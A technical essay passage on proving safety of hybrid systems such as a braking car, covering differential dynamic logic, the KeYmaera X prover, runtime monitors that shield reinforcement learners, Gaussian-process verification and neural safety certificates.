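If the car brakes for t seconds, it moves forward by vt − Bt²/2 and its speed falls to v − Bt. Its new braking distance is

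(v − Bt)²/(2B) = v²/(2B) − (vt − Bt²/2).

The gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so the margin between them stays the same. Braking therefore preserves the invariant.

If the car accelerates for t seconds, it moves forward by vt + At²/2 and its speed rises to v + At. To preserve the invariant, it needs

o − p − (vt + At²/2) > (v + At)²/(2B) for every t from 0 to T.

The invariant does not imply this. At 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m, the car still has 5 m more than its braking distance of 40 m. After half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s², the gap is 34.75 m, but the car now needs 44.1 m to stop. The attempted proof fails at this point, and the inequality it could not establish is the condition that the program lacks. The left side falls as t grows and the right side rises, so the hardest case is t = T. The missing test C is therefore

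o − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

At 20 m/s, with the values of A, B and T from the first section, the gap must exceed 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m.

| Gap at 20 m/s | Gap minus braking distance | After braking for 0.5 s | After accelerating for 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 5 m | 5 m | −9.35 m |
| 54.35 m | 14.35 m | 14.35 m | 0 m |
| 60 m | 20 m | 20 m | 5.65 m |

Platzer considers conditions like this the most valuable result of a proof besides the proof itself. An engineer may forget that the car gains speed before its next chance to brake, but the engineer cannot complete a sound proof until the program accounts for this.

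With disturbances, the worst case is a steady push forward of dmax, which strengthens the acceleration to A + dmax and weakens the brakes to B − dmax. The condition becomes

o − p > vT + (A + dmax)T²/2 + (v + (A + dmax)T)² / (2(B − dmax)).

If dmax is 1 m/s², the gap must exceed about 68.2 m. The lower bound dmin does not appear, because a headwind or an uphill slope only helps the car stop. (Fulton and Platzer's first example omits "o −" from this condition, but the runtime monitor that they give for the same model includes it.)

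### How a computer carries out the proof

A computer can do the same derivation by rewriting formulas. Each axiom of dL replaces a claim about a program with claims about smaller programs. For a choice between two programs, the axiom is

[α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P and [β]P,

which is why the proof above had to handle braking and accelerating separately. A similar axiom splits "α, then β" into two steps. For a differential equation with a known solution, another axiom substitutes the solution and adds "for every t ≥ 0". Platzer (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, works through a car with two gears in this way. After four kinds of rewriting, no program remains, only an inequality between polynomials.

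Tarski's theorem guarantees that a computer can decide such inequalities. The procedure, called quantifier elimination, turns a statement containing "for every t" into an equivalent one without t. Applied to acceleration, it produces the condition for C without anyone having to notice that t = T is the hardest case.

This route depends on having a usable solution. Suppose air resistance adds a term to the braking car's equation, so that v′ = −B − cv² for some positive c. The solution then contains a tangent function, which Tarski's procedure does not cover. Platzer warns that substituting solutions quickly leads to undecidable arithmetic, and that most differential equations have no closed-form solution.

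The alternative is to prove something about the motion from its rate of change alone. Let m be the margin o − p − v²/(2B). Since p′ = v, its rate of change is

m′ = −v − v·v′/B.

For plain braking, v′ = −B and m′ = 0, so the margin is constant, as the solution also showed. With air resistance, m′ = cv³/B, which is never negative, so the margin never shrinks and the invariant still holds. This proof doesn't use the tangent function. A condition provable in this way is called a *differential invariant*.

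Platzer and Yong Kiam Tan showed that, for polynomial differential equations, dL's axioms can prove or disprove the invariance of any condition written in real arithmetic. An engineer who proposes a candidate condition can therefore always get an answer in principle, but still has to find one that is both invariant and strong enough to imply safety.

### KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is a program that constructs and checks proofs in dL. Only its small core can accept a proof step. Platzer put the core at under 2,000 lines of code in 2019 and at "a few thousand" in his later survey. The core stores each axiom as a single formula and derives all other instances by one substitution mechanism. The procedures that search for proofs, called tactics, are outside the core, so a faulty tactic may fail to find a proof but cannot make the core accept an invalid one.

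Researchers have also verified the soundness of dL itself in two independent theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. The arithmetic is less reliable because KeYmaera X passes its final inequalities to Mathematica or the solver Z3, and an error in either could still lead to a false theorem. Verified implementations of the arithmetic exist, but Platzer acknowledges that they can't yet match these tools on polynomials of high degree.

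Mitsch objects that the main alternative, tools that compute reachable sets step by step, requires users to trust a large body of code. This is a practical concern because published proofs in the field have contained errors. According to Platzer, deriving results formally in dL exposed several mistakes in earlier methods for proving that a system reaches a goal and in Lyapunov functions that other researchers had reported.

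KeYmaera X automates much of the routine proof work. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which applies the prover to part of the Autoware self-driving software, highlights the prover's tactics for eliminating quantifiers and solving differential equations. A person usually still has to write the model, find the invariants, and guide the proof when the built-in search gets stuck.

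Better software cannot remove this need entirely, because the general problem is undecidable, meaning that every automatic method will fail on some hybrid systems. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) explains that safety is decidable for timed automata, in which every continuous variable is a clock, but undecidable even for rectangular hybrid automata, in which each variable's rate of change lies between two constants. Undecidability does not rule out a proof for a particular system, as the car shows.

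New proof rules can reduce such failures. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) derives rules for showing that a controller *can* keep a system inside a given set, by checking an inequality on a rate of change. The rules follow from dL's existing axioms, so they can become tactics without enlarging the trusted core. The paper leaves their implementation in KeYmaera X to future work.

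### Finding the envelope automatically

The car's guard takes a few lines of algebra to derive, but finding such conditions is often the hardest part of a design. Kabra and colleagues observe that engineers are good at listing the possible actions but much worse at identifying exactly when each one is safe, and that most first designs need repair before a proof succeeds. Their program, CESAR, takes a model whose starting condition and guards are left blank and fills them in.

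CESAR treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses an action, and an opponent decides how long the controller must wait, up to T seconds, before it can choose again. The controller wins if the system stays safe forever. The best possible starting condition describes exactly the states from which the controller has a winning strategy. The game has no last round, so a program cannot find these states by playing it to the end.

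CESAR first simplifies the problem by having the controller pick one action and keep it forever. In one of its benchmarks, a train with the same equations as the car must not pass a point e. Braking forever is the safest thing the train can do, so the simplification excludes no safe starting states. It also removes the loop from the program, and quantifier elimination then gives the starting condition e − p > v²/(2B). An action is permissible if one cycle of it preserves this condition. For acceleration, CESAR obtains the same formula as the derivation above, without being given the invariant.

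Some systems have to switch actions to stay safe. In another benchmark, a robot moves through an L-shaped corridor at constant speed and can go only left or down. In the vertical part it can go down forever, but in the horizontal part it must first go left and then turn. CESAR therefore also covers strategies that switch once, twice and so on. One switch is enough for the corridor, as long as the robot cannot cross the corridor's width between two decisions. A power station that must produce energy before it can deliver it needs two switches.

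CESAR filled in the blanks for all eight of its benchmarks on a laptop, taking 14 to 49 seconds for each. KeYmaera X then confirmed each solution in 8 to 44 seconds. An envelope that permits no starting states is always correct, so a solution must also be judged by how much it permits. For six of the eight benchmarks, Kabra and colleagues showed by hand that no safe envelope could permit more. The other two, a parachute jump and a vehicle that steers along curves, have differential equations without usable solutions, so CESAR had to approximate.

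Quantifier elimination limits the problems CESAR can handle, because its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. One benchmark that took 26 seconds would have exceeded a 20-minute limit if CESAR had not simplified its formulas at intermediate stages.

*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to systems with an active opponent and to goals as well as safety. Its program solved five new problems in 21 to 233 seconds each, none of which CESAR could handle. In one, a car must keep a safe distance from another car that may brake suddenly. In another, a surgical robot must damp the surgeon's movements so that the tool stays within set boundaries. The damping factor can be any non-negative number, so the controller has infinitely many actions.

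The symbolic approach is a disadvantage when the problem does not need it. On 25 randomly generated problems in which a quadcopter must avoid obstacles and reach a safe area, the new program solved 17 and ran out of time on 8, while a rival tool, NYCS, solved all 25. Every quantity in these problems was a specific number, which suits NYCS. NYCS cannot produce a formula that covers all values of A, B and T, so it would have to run again for each combination.

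### Proofs written by a language model

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) describe interactive proof by experts as the bottleneck of the approach and use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to do this work. GPT-5 proposes a tactic, KeYmaera X runs it and reports where it failed, and GPT-5 summarises the attempt and tries again.

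They tested this on five problems that KeYmaera X's built-in automation could not solve. In one, a forest department must keep predator and prey populations above minimum levels by adding animals at unpredictable intervals. The department can add exactly enough animals to bring the populations to equilibrium, where they stay constant however long the next interval lasts. To turn this idea into a proof, the language model had to pick a rarely used rule for differential equations and find an invariant with ten conditions, and its final script was 49 lines long.

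GPT-5 found proofs for all five problems, within a limit of eight runs and 24 dollars each. When it received the full record of earlier attempts instead of summaries, it solved only two. GPT-5 also found control envelopes for four of the five. A human expert had taken three days to prove one of the problems, a cooling system for a nuclear power plant, though Kabra and colleagues call this figure anecdotal.

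A language model is a safer assistant here than in most engineering work because KeYmaera X checks every proof step, so a wrong suggestion only wastes time. However, the result covers only five problems, which the researchers designed themselves, and people wrote the system models. If a language model also wrote the equations, a proof checker could not detect that they described the wrong system.

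### What the approach costs

One objection is that someone has to write the equations. Platzer replies that black-box methods also need strong assumptions before they can predict anything, and that the engineer must often supply these explicitly, as with a Lipschitz constant. This reply works well against methods that rely on smoothness but is less convincing against random testing, which needs no equations.

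The equations can also be simple, since the envelope leaves out everything that does not affect safety. The car's model omits the engine, the tyres and the learning algorithm. Such short models exist for cars, trains and aircraft because their motion follows well-understood physics. For a robot that folds laundry, it is much less clear what the equations would be, or even which states are unsafe. A later section covers what happens when the equations are wrong.

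Proving safety from an explicit model also requires skilled labour. Platzer argues that the benefits justify this labour wherever a mistake could kill people or cause large financial losses. His case is stronger because an envelope proof remains valid for every new controller that stays within the envelope, whereas a statistical test must start again after each software update. The 2026 results suggest that the proofs may also come to require much less labour.

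The third drawback is that a guard can forbid actions that would be safe. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, the guard for disturbances of up to 1 m/s² forbids acceleration, even though on a calm, level road the car could accelerate for half a second and still stop with 5.65 m to spare. Mitsch concedes that an envelope may be overly conservative, and he lists as an open challenge how to determine which is wrong when a learned controller's predictions disagree with an envelope.

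For the car, the caution comes from the bound on the disturbance, not from the proof. No weaker guard would be safe for the same bounds, because the car hits the obstacle if the gap is no larger than the guard requires and the worst disturbance occurs while the car accelerates and then brakes. For systems like the parachute jump, where CESAR has to approximate, the method itself may add some caution.

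A better measurement of the disturbance makes the envelope less restrictive. Because dmax is a symbol in the proof, the engineer only has to insert the new number. If dmax falls from 1 to 0.2 m/s², the required gap at 20 m/s falls from 68.2 m to 56.7 m. However, the smaller bound must hold for the rest of the approach. With dmax = 0.2 m/s², a car at 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle can still stop, because its worst-case braking distance is 41.7 m. If the road then turns downhill and dmax returns to 1 m/s², the car may need 50 m, and even immediate braking may not prevent a collision.

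## How proof and learning use the same model

Proving that the car is safe requires its equations in written form, while learning requires only something that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, such as a simulator or the car itself. An explicit model can serve both purposes, because a short program that solves p′ = v and v′ = a + d is a simulator. A simulator that engineers can run but not inspect can't be used for the proof, because its equations are unavailable.

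The hybrid program bounds the disturbance d but doesn't fix its value, so a simulator built from the model also needs a way to choose d at every step, usually at random. The learner adapts to the distribution of those choices, while the proof covers every value within the bounds. A learner trained with mild disturbances may therefore try to accelerate where the proof rules it out.

The model used for both proof and learning can be written by an engineer or learned from data. If it is learned from data, the guarantee also needs a bound on the model's error.

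### From a proof to a check on each action

A control envelope is a set of conditions in a proof, and a learned controller is a program that proposes one action after another. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method, implemented in KeYmaera X, connects the two by turning a proved model into a runtime monitor. The monitor is an arithmetic formula that the car's computer can evaluate before it carries out an action.

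The safety proof covers all runs of the model. The monitor checks whether a proposed action belongs to at least one of them. Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how dL expresses this check. If a⁺, p⁺ and v⁺ are the values after the controller has chosen, the check for the car is

⟨(?C ; a := A) ∪ a := −B⟩ (a = a⁺ and p = p⁺ and v = v⁺).

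The prover then removes the program step by step, as it does in a safety proof. The choice between two programs becomes "or", the test becomes "and", and each assignment becomes a substitution. What remains is

(C and a⁺ = A and p⁺ = p and v⁺ = v) or (a⁺ = −B and p⁺ = p and v⁺ = v).

This formula is true for some values and false for others, so nobody can prove it in advance. The car's computer finishes the proof at each decision by inserting the measured numbers. If the formula is true, the safety proof covers the proposed action. The difficult reasoning happened beforehand, so the check takes only a few multiplications.

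Fulton and Platzer give the monitor for the car with disturbances. It permits acceleration under the condition derived in the previous section, and braking if the gap exceeds the worst-case braking distance. Both cases also require that the controller has not changed the recorded position or speed. With dmax = 1 m/s², the threshold at 20 m/s is 68.2 m for acceleration and 50 m for braking.

| Gap at 20 m/s | Accelerate | Brake |
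|---|---|---|
| 75 m | permitted | permitted |
| 60 m | rejected | permitted |
| 45 m | rejected | rejected |

In the last row, the gap is shorter than the worst-case braking distance, so the proof covers neither action. A car that starts with enough room and takes only permitted actions never reaches such a state, as long as the disturbance stays within its bounds. If it did, braking would still be the sensible response, but the proof would not guarantee that the car stops in time.

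For some models, deriving the monitor makes its condition stricter than necessary. The monitor may then reject safe actions, but it never accepts an action that the proof does not cover.

### Learning inside the envelope

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) describes building controllers that are both safe and optimal for hybrid systems as intricately hard. With a monitor, often called a *shield*, the proof determines which actions are safe, and the learner looks for the best of them.

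Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combine a monitor with an arbitrary learning algorithm and call the result Justified Speculative Control. In outline, it works as follows:

```
1  start in an allowed state, with no previous action
2  repeat until the episode ends:
3      if the last movement fits the verified model:
4          choose among the actions that the monitor permits
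5      otherwise:
6          choose among all actions
7      carry out the action and observe the new state
8      let the learner update itself
```

Line 1 requires a starting state that the proof covers. Line 3 uses a second monitor, which compares the observed motion with the differential equations. The first check passes automatically because nothing has moved yet. Line 4 removes the unsafe actions before the learner chooses. For the car at 60 m, only braking is left.

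The method's name comes from lines 5 and 6. If the car has moved in a way the model rules out, the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe, so the learner is justified in speculating. A later section examines what happens then. Lines 7 and 8 are ordinary reinforcement learning. The update can change a Q-table or the weights of a neural network.

The learner chooses from a shortened list of actions, so it always records the action the car carried out. If a filter silently replaced acceleration with braking, the learner would record the result of braking as the result of accelerating, which could corrupt the learning.

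By the safety theorem, every state the learner visits is safe if the dL formula for the model is valid and the model is accurate. The model is accurate if, whenever the controller takes a permitted action, the differential equations allow the real outcome. The proof relies on the model's loop invariant, which every permitted action preserves.

This argument does not depend on how the learner chooses actions, so even a learner that picks permitted ones at random is safe from its first trial. The theorem also covers continuous states, for which Q-learning's convergence proof fails. The theorem does not guarantee that the learner finds a good policy.

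### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which one car follows another. The state is the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The follower can open the gap, close it or hold it steady. The envelope always permits opening the gap, but permits closing it only if the follower could still recover after doing so.

They trained ordinary Q-learning on a discretised version of this system, with and without the monitors. They then ran each finished policy from all 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. A run counted as "steady" if the follower neither crashed nor lost the leading car.

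| Training steps | Monitored: crash | Monitored: falls behind | Monitored: steady | Ordinary: crash | Ordinary: falls behind | Ordinary: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The absence of crashes follows from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The number of steady runs is more informative. After 100,000 steps, the monitored learner had more than six times as many as the ordinary one. But it still fell behind the leading car from 96% of the starting states, which would make it useless as a cruise control. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored learner also fell behind less often, but their table shows the opposite. From most of the states where the ordinary learner crashed, the monitored one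 fell behind.

The ordinary learner was also a weak baseline. With three actions in at least 12,848 states, 100,000 steps allow fewer than three trials per state-action pair on average. The experiment therefore suggests that a monitor helps a learner with little experience, but it does not show how the two learners would compare after thorough training.

### Blaming the right action

The monitor can also provide a reward. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 51 m from the obstacle, with no disturbance. It accelerates for half a second, then brakes, and about three seconds later hits the obstacle at nearly 6 m/s. Only the first of the controller's eight decisions was wrong. An ordinary learner receives the penalty after the last decision and needs many more approaches to the obstacle to trace the crash back to the first decision. Platzer argues that a monitor speeds up learning because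 it identifies the unsafe action immediately.

Qian and Mitsch turn the monitor's yes-or-no output into a number. They replace each inequality with the margin by which it holds, "and" with the smaller of two margins, and "or" with the larger. Accelerating from 20 m/s requires a gap of 54.35 m, so with a gap of 51 m the margin is −3.35. A satisfied equation such as p⁺ = p always has a margin of zero. Taking the minimum would then hide a positive margin elsewhere, so Qian and Mitsch ignore equations that hold.

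The basic scheme adds the margin to the reward only when it is negative, because rewarding large positive margins might teach the car to stay far from every obstacle instead of making progress. Suppose the car earns one point per metre travelled. Over the next half second, accelerating at 51 m earns 10.25 points for distance and loses 3.35 for the negative margin, leaving 6.9. Braking, the safe action, earns 9.375.

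The penalty may be too weak for small violations. At 54 m, the margin is −0.35, so accelerating earns 9.9 points, more than braking, even though it makes a crash unavoidable. Qian and Mitsch suggest rescaling the penalty, for example by cubing it. Cubing turns −3.35 into −37.6 but shrinks −0.35 to −0.04. Adding a fixed penalty for every violation would avoid this problem, and their definition of a scaling function permits it.

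Even a well-scaled reward only encourages safe behaviour. Qian and Mitsch also warn that a shield used only during training can make the finished controller less safe, unless it has specifically learned to return to safe states. Platzer recommends keeping the monitor in place after deployment.

The filter becomes unnecessary if someone proves that the network always satisfies the monitor. Mitsch proposes using the monitor as the specification for a network verifier. The envelope's proof covers the motion, so checking the network alone establishes safety for an unlimited time. If the verifier finds inputs for which the network violates the monitor, engineers can retrain the network or keep the filter for those inputs. Most network verifiers handle only linear conditions, but the car's monitor contains v². Teuber and colleagues developed a method to extend existing verifiers to such conditions.

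### Down to machine code

A correct monitor can still fail if a programmer implements it incorrectly or the computer rounds a number the wrong way. For example, if the required gap is 54.35 m and the actual gap is slightly less, a rounding error may cause the monitor to permit acceleration.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) automatically produces a chain of proofs linking a dL model to an executable program. It covers the differences between real numbers and machine arithmetic, and between a model that leaves choices open and machine code that must make them. It covers the difference between physics and its equations only by generating a monitor, a check that runs while the machine operates. The finished program takes proposed actions from any unverified controller, including a neural network, and rejects those that fail the monitor.

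The chain uses the provers KeYmaera X, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL. Bohrer and colleagues tested the resulting controllers on ordinary robot hardware. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* (2019), from the same project, applied the approach to robots that drive from point to point. Platzer concludes that these tools can eliminate safety-relevant control error, but only if sensor errors stay within known bounds. He regards justifying those bounds as the harder problem.

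### Learning the model as well

Some machines are too poorly understood to model adequately in advance. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) start from a rough model and improve it with safely collected data. They write the next state as h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is the rough model and g is its unknown error.

They represent g by a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every state and action, including untried ones. The process models g as a random function, and its *kernel* sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. One common kernel gives a correlation of exp(−r²/2) between values at inputs a distance r apart. If the standard deviation is 1 everywhere before any data are collected, then after one exact measurement it is √(1 − exp(−r²)) at distance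 r from the measured input. That is 0.10 at a distance of 0.1, 0.80 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3.

The guarantee requires the model to be *well calibrated*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within β standard deviations of the prediction for all states, actions and stages of learning at once. The method also requires Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the policy, a starting policy that works in some small region, and a Lyapunov function.

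A Lyapunov function v is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step from a state with v(x) ≤ c lowers v, then the system never leaves that set of states and eventually reaches the goal. Such a set is called a *region of attraction*. Berkenkamp and colleagues check the decrease on a grid. If every state is within τ of a grid point, it is enough that

v(μ(x)) + Lᵥ·β·σ(x) < v(x) − L·τ

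at every grid point x in the region, where μ(x) and σ(x) are the predicted next state and its standard deviation under the policy. Lᵥ is the Lipschitz constant of v, and L is a constant calculated from those of v, the dynamics and the policy. The term with β allows for the model's error, and L·τ allows for the states between grid points, as in the grid method described earlier.

In the earlier car example, the speed deviation x follows x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.5u, and the rule u = −0.8x halves it at every step. For deviations between −1 and 1 and v(x) = x², their formula gives L = 5.24. With τ = 0.01, v must fall by more than 0.052 plus the allowance for the model's error. At x = 0.5, v falls by 0.1875, so if β = 2, the check succeeds when σ is below about 0.034. At x = 0.1, v falls by only 0.0075, and the check fails even with a perfect model. A finer grid would let the check succeed closer to the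 goal, but never right beside it, because v is already close to zero there and can barely fall. The method relies on the starting policy in that area.

Learning then runs in a loop. The program adjusts the policy, finds the largest region that passes the check, and looks inside it for a state and action whose outcome is very uncertain but still predictable enough to keep the system in the region. It tries that action and adds the measurement to the model. The action is allowed to raise v, because the current policy can bring the system back from anywhere in the region. More data reduce σ, so more states pass the check and the region grows.

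Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no such experiment takes the system out of its true region of attraction. They also prove that after finitely many measurements the learner has explored at least as much as an idealised learner that knows the outcomes inside the safe set to within a fixed error. These results require exact knowledge of the state and a bound on a *norm* of g, a combined measure of the function's size and roughness.

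They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. The motor is too weak to recover once the rod leans too far. The rough model assumed too small a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region. The learned policy also performed much better than the initial policy, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

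This success does not fully test the theorem, because the experiment used β = 2 instead of the larger value that the proof requires. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that with β = 2, the decrease condition holds with high probability for each state separately, not for all states together. If the errors are normally distributed, a band of two standard deviations misses the true value at about 45 of every 1,000 grid points on average, but the proof requires the band to contain the true value at all of them. The practical version also loses the exploration guarantee.

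### Verifying a system known only from data

A region of attraction guarantees stability, but a task may require more, such as reaching one area while avoiding another. In *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025) verify such tasks from a fixed set of noisy measurements. They divide the state space into cells and calculate which next states the Gaussian process predicts for each cell. They then build an *interval Markov decision process*, which gives each transition probability a range because the data cannot determine its exact value.

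Suppose the predictions from one cell fill the range from 0.25 to 0.35, and a target cell covers 0.2 to 0.4. An error of less than 0.05 cannot carry the system out of the target cell. If the error stays below 0.05 with probability at least 0.98, the system moves to the target cell with probability between 0.98 and 1, and to any other cell with probability at most 0.02. If the predictions instead fill the range from 0.35 to 0.45, they cross the cell boundary at 0.4, and the probability interval for each cell beside it runs from 0 to 1.

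A model checker then uses the worst values within the intervals to calculate bounds on the probability that the system completes its task. It sorts the cells into those from which the system certainly meets the requirement, those from which it certainly does not, and those that remain undecided.

These intervals depend on β, which in this method is

β = B + R·√(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B is a bound on the norm of the unknown function, R describes the measurement noise, and Γ is an upper limit on how much information the data can contain. Skovbekk and colleagues object that many earlier studies estimated B and Γ by rules of thumb, which strictly speaking invalidates the guarantee, and they derive formulas for both. With 2,000 measurements, R = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, their bound on Γ makes the second term about 0.53, so B usually matters more.

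Their formula for B is not correct in general. It divides the function's largest absolute value by the square root of the smallest kernel value between any two states. For a function that rises steadily from −0.1 at x = −0.1 to 0.1 at x = 0.1, the formula gives a norm bound of about 0.10 with the kernel from their case studies, but every function with those two end values has a norm of at least 1. The proof compares two matrices entry by entry, which does not establish the required property. An engineer must therefore justify B in some other way before relying on the guarantee.

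In a case study of a two-dimensional linear system, the probability intervals computed from 100 measurements were on average 48 times as wide as those calculated from the known equations. With 2,000 measurements, they were on average 16 times as wide, and the computing time rose from 2.9 to 140 seconds.

For the largest example, a vehicle with three state variables and an existing controller, Skovbekk and colleagues generated 100,000 measurements. The program started with 280 cells and repeatedly divided the undecided ones, reaching 309,092 cells after 35 hours. By then, the undecided share of the state space had fallen from 61% to 24%, and the program had certified 49% as meeting the requirement. This example is also the most exposed to the error in the formula for B, because the program calculated a separate constant for each small region.

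### Who supplies the bounds, and what the filter costs

An engineer who writes the model by hand supplies the equations and a bound such as dmax. Using a Gaussian process lets the engineer leave out most of the equations, but it requires a kernel, a noise bound and the norm B. Berkenkamp and colleagues' method also needs Lipschitz constants and a Lyapunov function. The engineer can probably estimate dmax from brake tests and road gradients, but B has no comparable physical meaning, which may be why so many researchers have guessed it.

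The learned model has the advantage of becoming less conservative automatically as new data arrive, whereas someone must measure the disturbance again before lowering dmax. The two approaches can also be combined, since the engineer's equations could serve as Berkenkamp and colleagues' rough model h.

Justified Speculative Control protects the machine from its first action, and Berkenkamp and colleagues' loop does so with high probability inside a region that starts small. Skovbekk and colleagues' method does not protect the machine during data collection. Their simulated measurements came from the whole state space, including the areas the vehicle was supposed to avoid. On a real machine, the data would have to come from somewhere else, such as earlier operation under a trusted controller.

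A filter reduces reward whenever the best action is safe but the proof does not cover it. The experiments above do not measure this loss because they do not compare the filtered controller with the best possible one. Fulton and Platzer compared their method with a poorly trained learner, and Berkenkamp and colleagues compared theirs with its own starting policy.

For the car, part of the cost comes from the number of available actions. At 20 m/s and 52 m from the obstacle, with no disturbance, the monitor rejects acceleration at 2 m/s², and the only alternative is to brake fully, which slows the car to 17.5 m/s in half a second. Suppose the model allowed any acceleration a between −5 and 2 m/s². The condition would then be

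o − p > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B),

which permits values of a up to about 0.93 m/s². A filter that *projects* the proposal, meaning that it picks the nearest permitted action, would let the car speed up slightly to 20.5 m/s. It would be just as safe and interfere far less.

### One model or two

If the proof and the learner use the same model, an error in the model may affect both. Suppose the model omits brake temperature. The proof then assumes cool brakes, and the brakes never overheat in a simulator built from the same equations. The monitor permits acceleration on a long descent, and a reward derived from that monitor does not penalise it. A separately developed simulator that included brake temperature might have exposed the problem during training.

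However, a second model helps only if someone compares the two. Suppose a simulator measures the car's position at its centre, while the verified model measures it at the front bumper, 2 m ahead. Both models are correct and pass their own tests. But if the monitor receives the simulator's position, it overestimates every gap by 2 m and permits actions that lead to a collision. With a single model, the simulator and the monitor would use the same definition of position.

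Mitsch suggests ways to make such comparisons systematic. Many learning algorithms include a *critic*, a function that predicts how well an action will turn out. Engineers could compare its predictions with the conditions in the envelope, although a disagreement would not show which is wrong. They could also record the monitor's safety margins in simulation and compare them with those on the real machine. A consistent difference would suggest that the machine is operating under conditions the simulator did not represent.

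Justified Speculative Control needs the verified model only for its monitors, so the learner can train in a more detailed simulator or on the car itself. At every step, the motion monitor compares the verified model with the simulator or car. In the brake example, it would detect that the car was slowing down less than the equations allow, possibly before the gap became too short to stop.

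## The case for training a controller together with a checkable certificate

Every proof in the last two sections needed a person or program to supply its central idea. For the car, an engineer or the program CESAR had to find the condition that every cycle preserves, and Berkenkamp and colleagues' method needed its user to provide a Lyapunov function. Such functions are hard to find but much easier to check. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, even if the two numbers were guessed.

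Some researchers therefore train a neural network to learn the function, usually together with a second network that learns the controller. Training is unreliable and often produces a function that doesn't work. But a sound checker never accepts a false certificate, so if the function must pass one before the controller is used, bad training wastes time without making the system less safe. KeYmaera X protects against a language model's bad suggestions in the same way.

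Older programs compute certificates by searching for polynomials that are sums of squares, and therefore never negative. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) points out that this works only for polynomial dynamics and scales poorly with the number of dimensions. Neural certificates don't require the dynamics to be polynomial.

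### What a certificate must satisfy

A certificate V turns a claim about unlimited time into inequalities about a single step. In the table, V is the certificate's value at the current state, V⁺ is its value one step later, and E[V⁺] is the expected value of V⁺ under random noise. The constants satisfy ε > 0 and λ > 1.

| Certificate | At starting states | At unsafe states | At each step | What follows |
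|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | no condition | no condition | V⁺ < V, except at the goal | the system approaches the goal |
| Barrier certificate | V < 0 | V ≥ 0 | V⁺ < 0 wherever V < 0 | the system never enters an unsafe state |
| Ranking supermartingale | no condition | no condition | E[V⁺] ≤ V − ε outside the target | the system reaches the target with probability 1 |
| Stochastic barrier function | V ≤ 1 | V ≥ λ | E[V⁺] ≤ V wherever V ≤ λ | the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − 1/λ |
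| Reach-avoid supermartingale | V ≤ 1 | V ≥ λ | E[V⁺] ≤ V − ε outside the target, wherever V ≤ λ | the system reaches the target before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/λ |

A Lyapunov function must also be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and it guarantees convergence only from states in a region of attraction. The three certificates for random systems must never be negative.

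The car's loop invariant gives the barrier certificate V = v²/(2B) − (o − p), which is the braking distance minus the gap. At 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, V = 40 − 45 = −5. At the obstacle or beyond it, the gap is zero or negative, so V is at least zero. The condition for accelerating ensures that V stays negative from one decision to the next.

Noise can sometimes make V rise even under the best controller, so for random systems the inequalities limit only V's expected next value. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, such as a gambler's money when the odds favour the casino.

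### From expected decrease to a probability

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale and proved its probability bound. In the proof, a run stops as soon as the system reaches the target or V reaches λ. Let X equal V until the run stops, and then stay at 0 if the system reached the target first and at λ otherwise.

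X never rises in expectation and starts at no more than 1, so its expected value after any number of steps is at most 1. Let q be the probability that V has reached λ by then. Since X equals λ with probability q and is never negative,

λ·q ≤ E[X] ≤ 1, so q ≤ 1/λ.

Every unsafe state has V ≥ λ, so the probability that the system enters one before reaching the target is at most 1/λ, no matter how many steps it runs.

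The constant ε prevents a run from continuing forever. Until the run stops, X falls by at least ε per step on average. X starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε. The run therefore stops with probability 1, and it stops at the target with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. To certify a probability p, the designer sets λ = 1/(1 − p), which is 10 for 90% and 1,000 for 99.9%.

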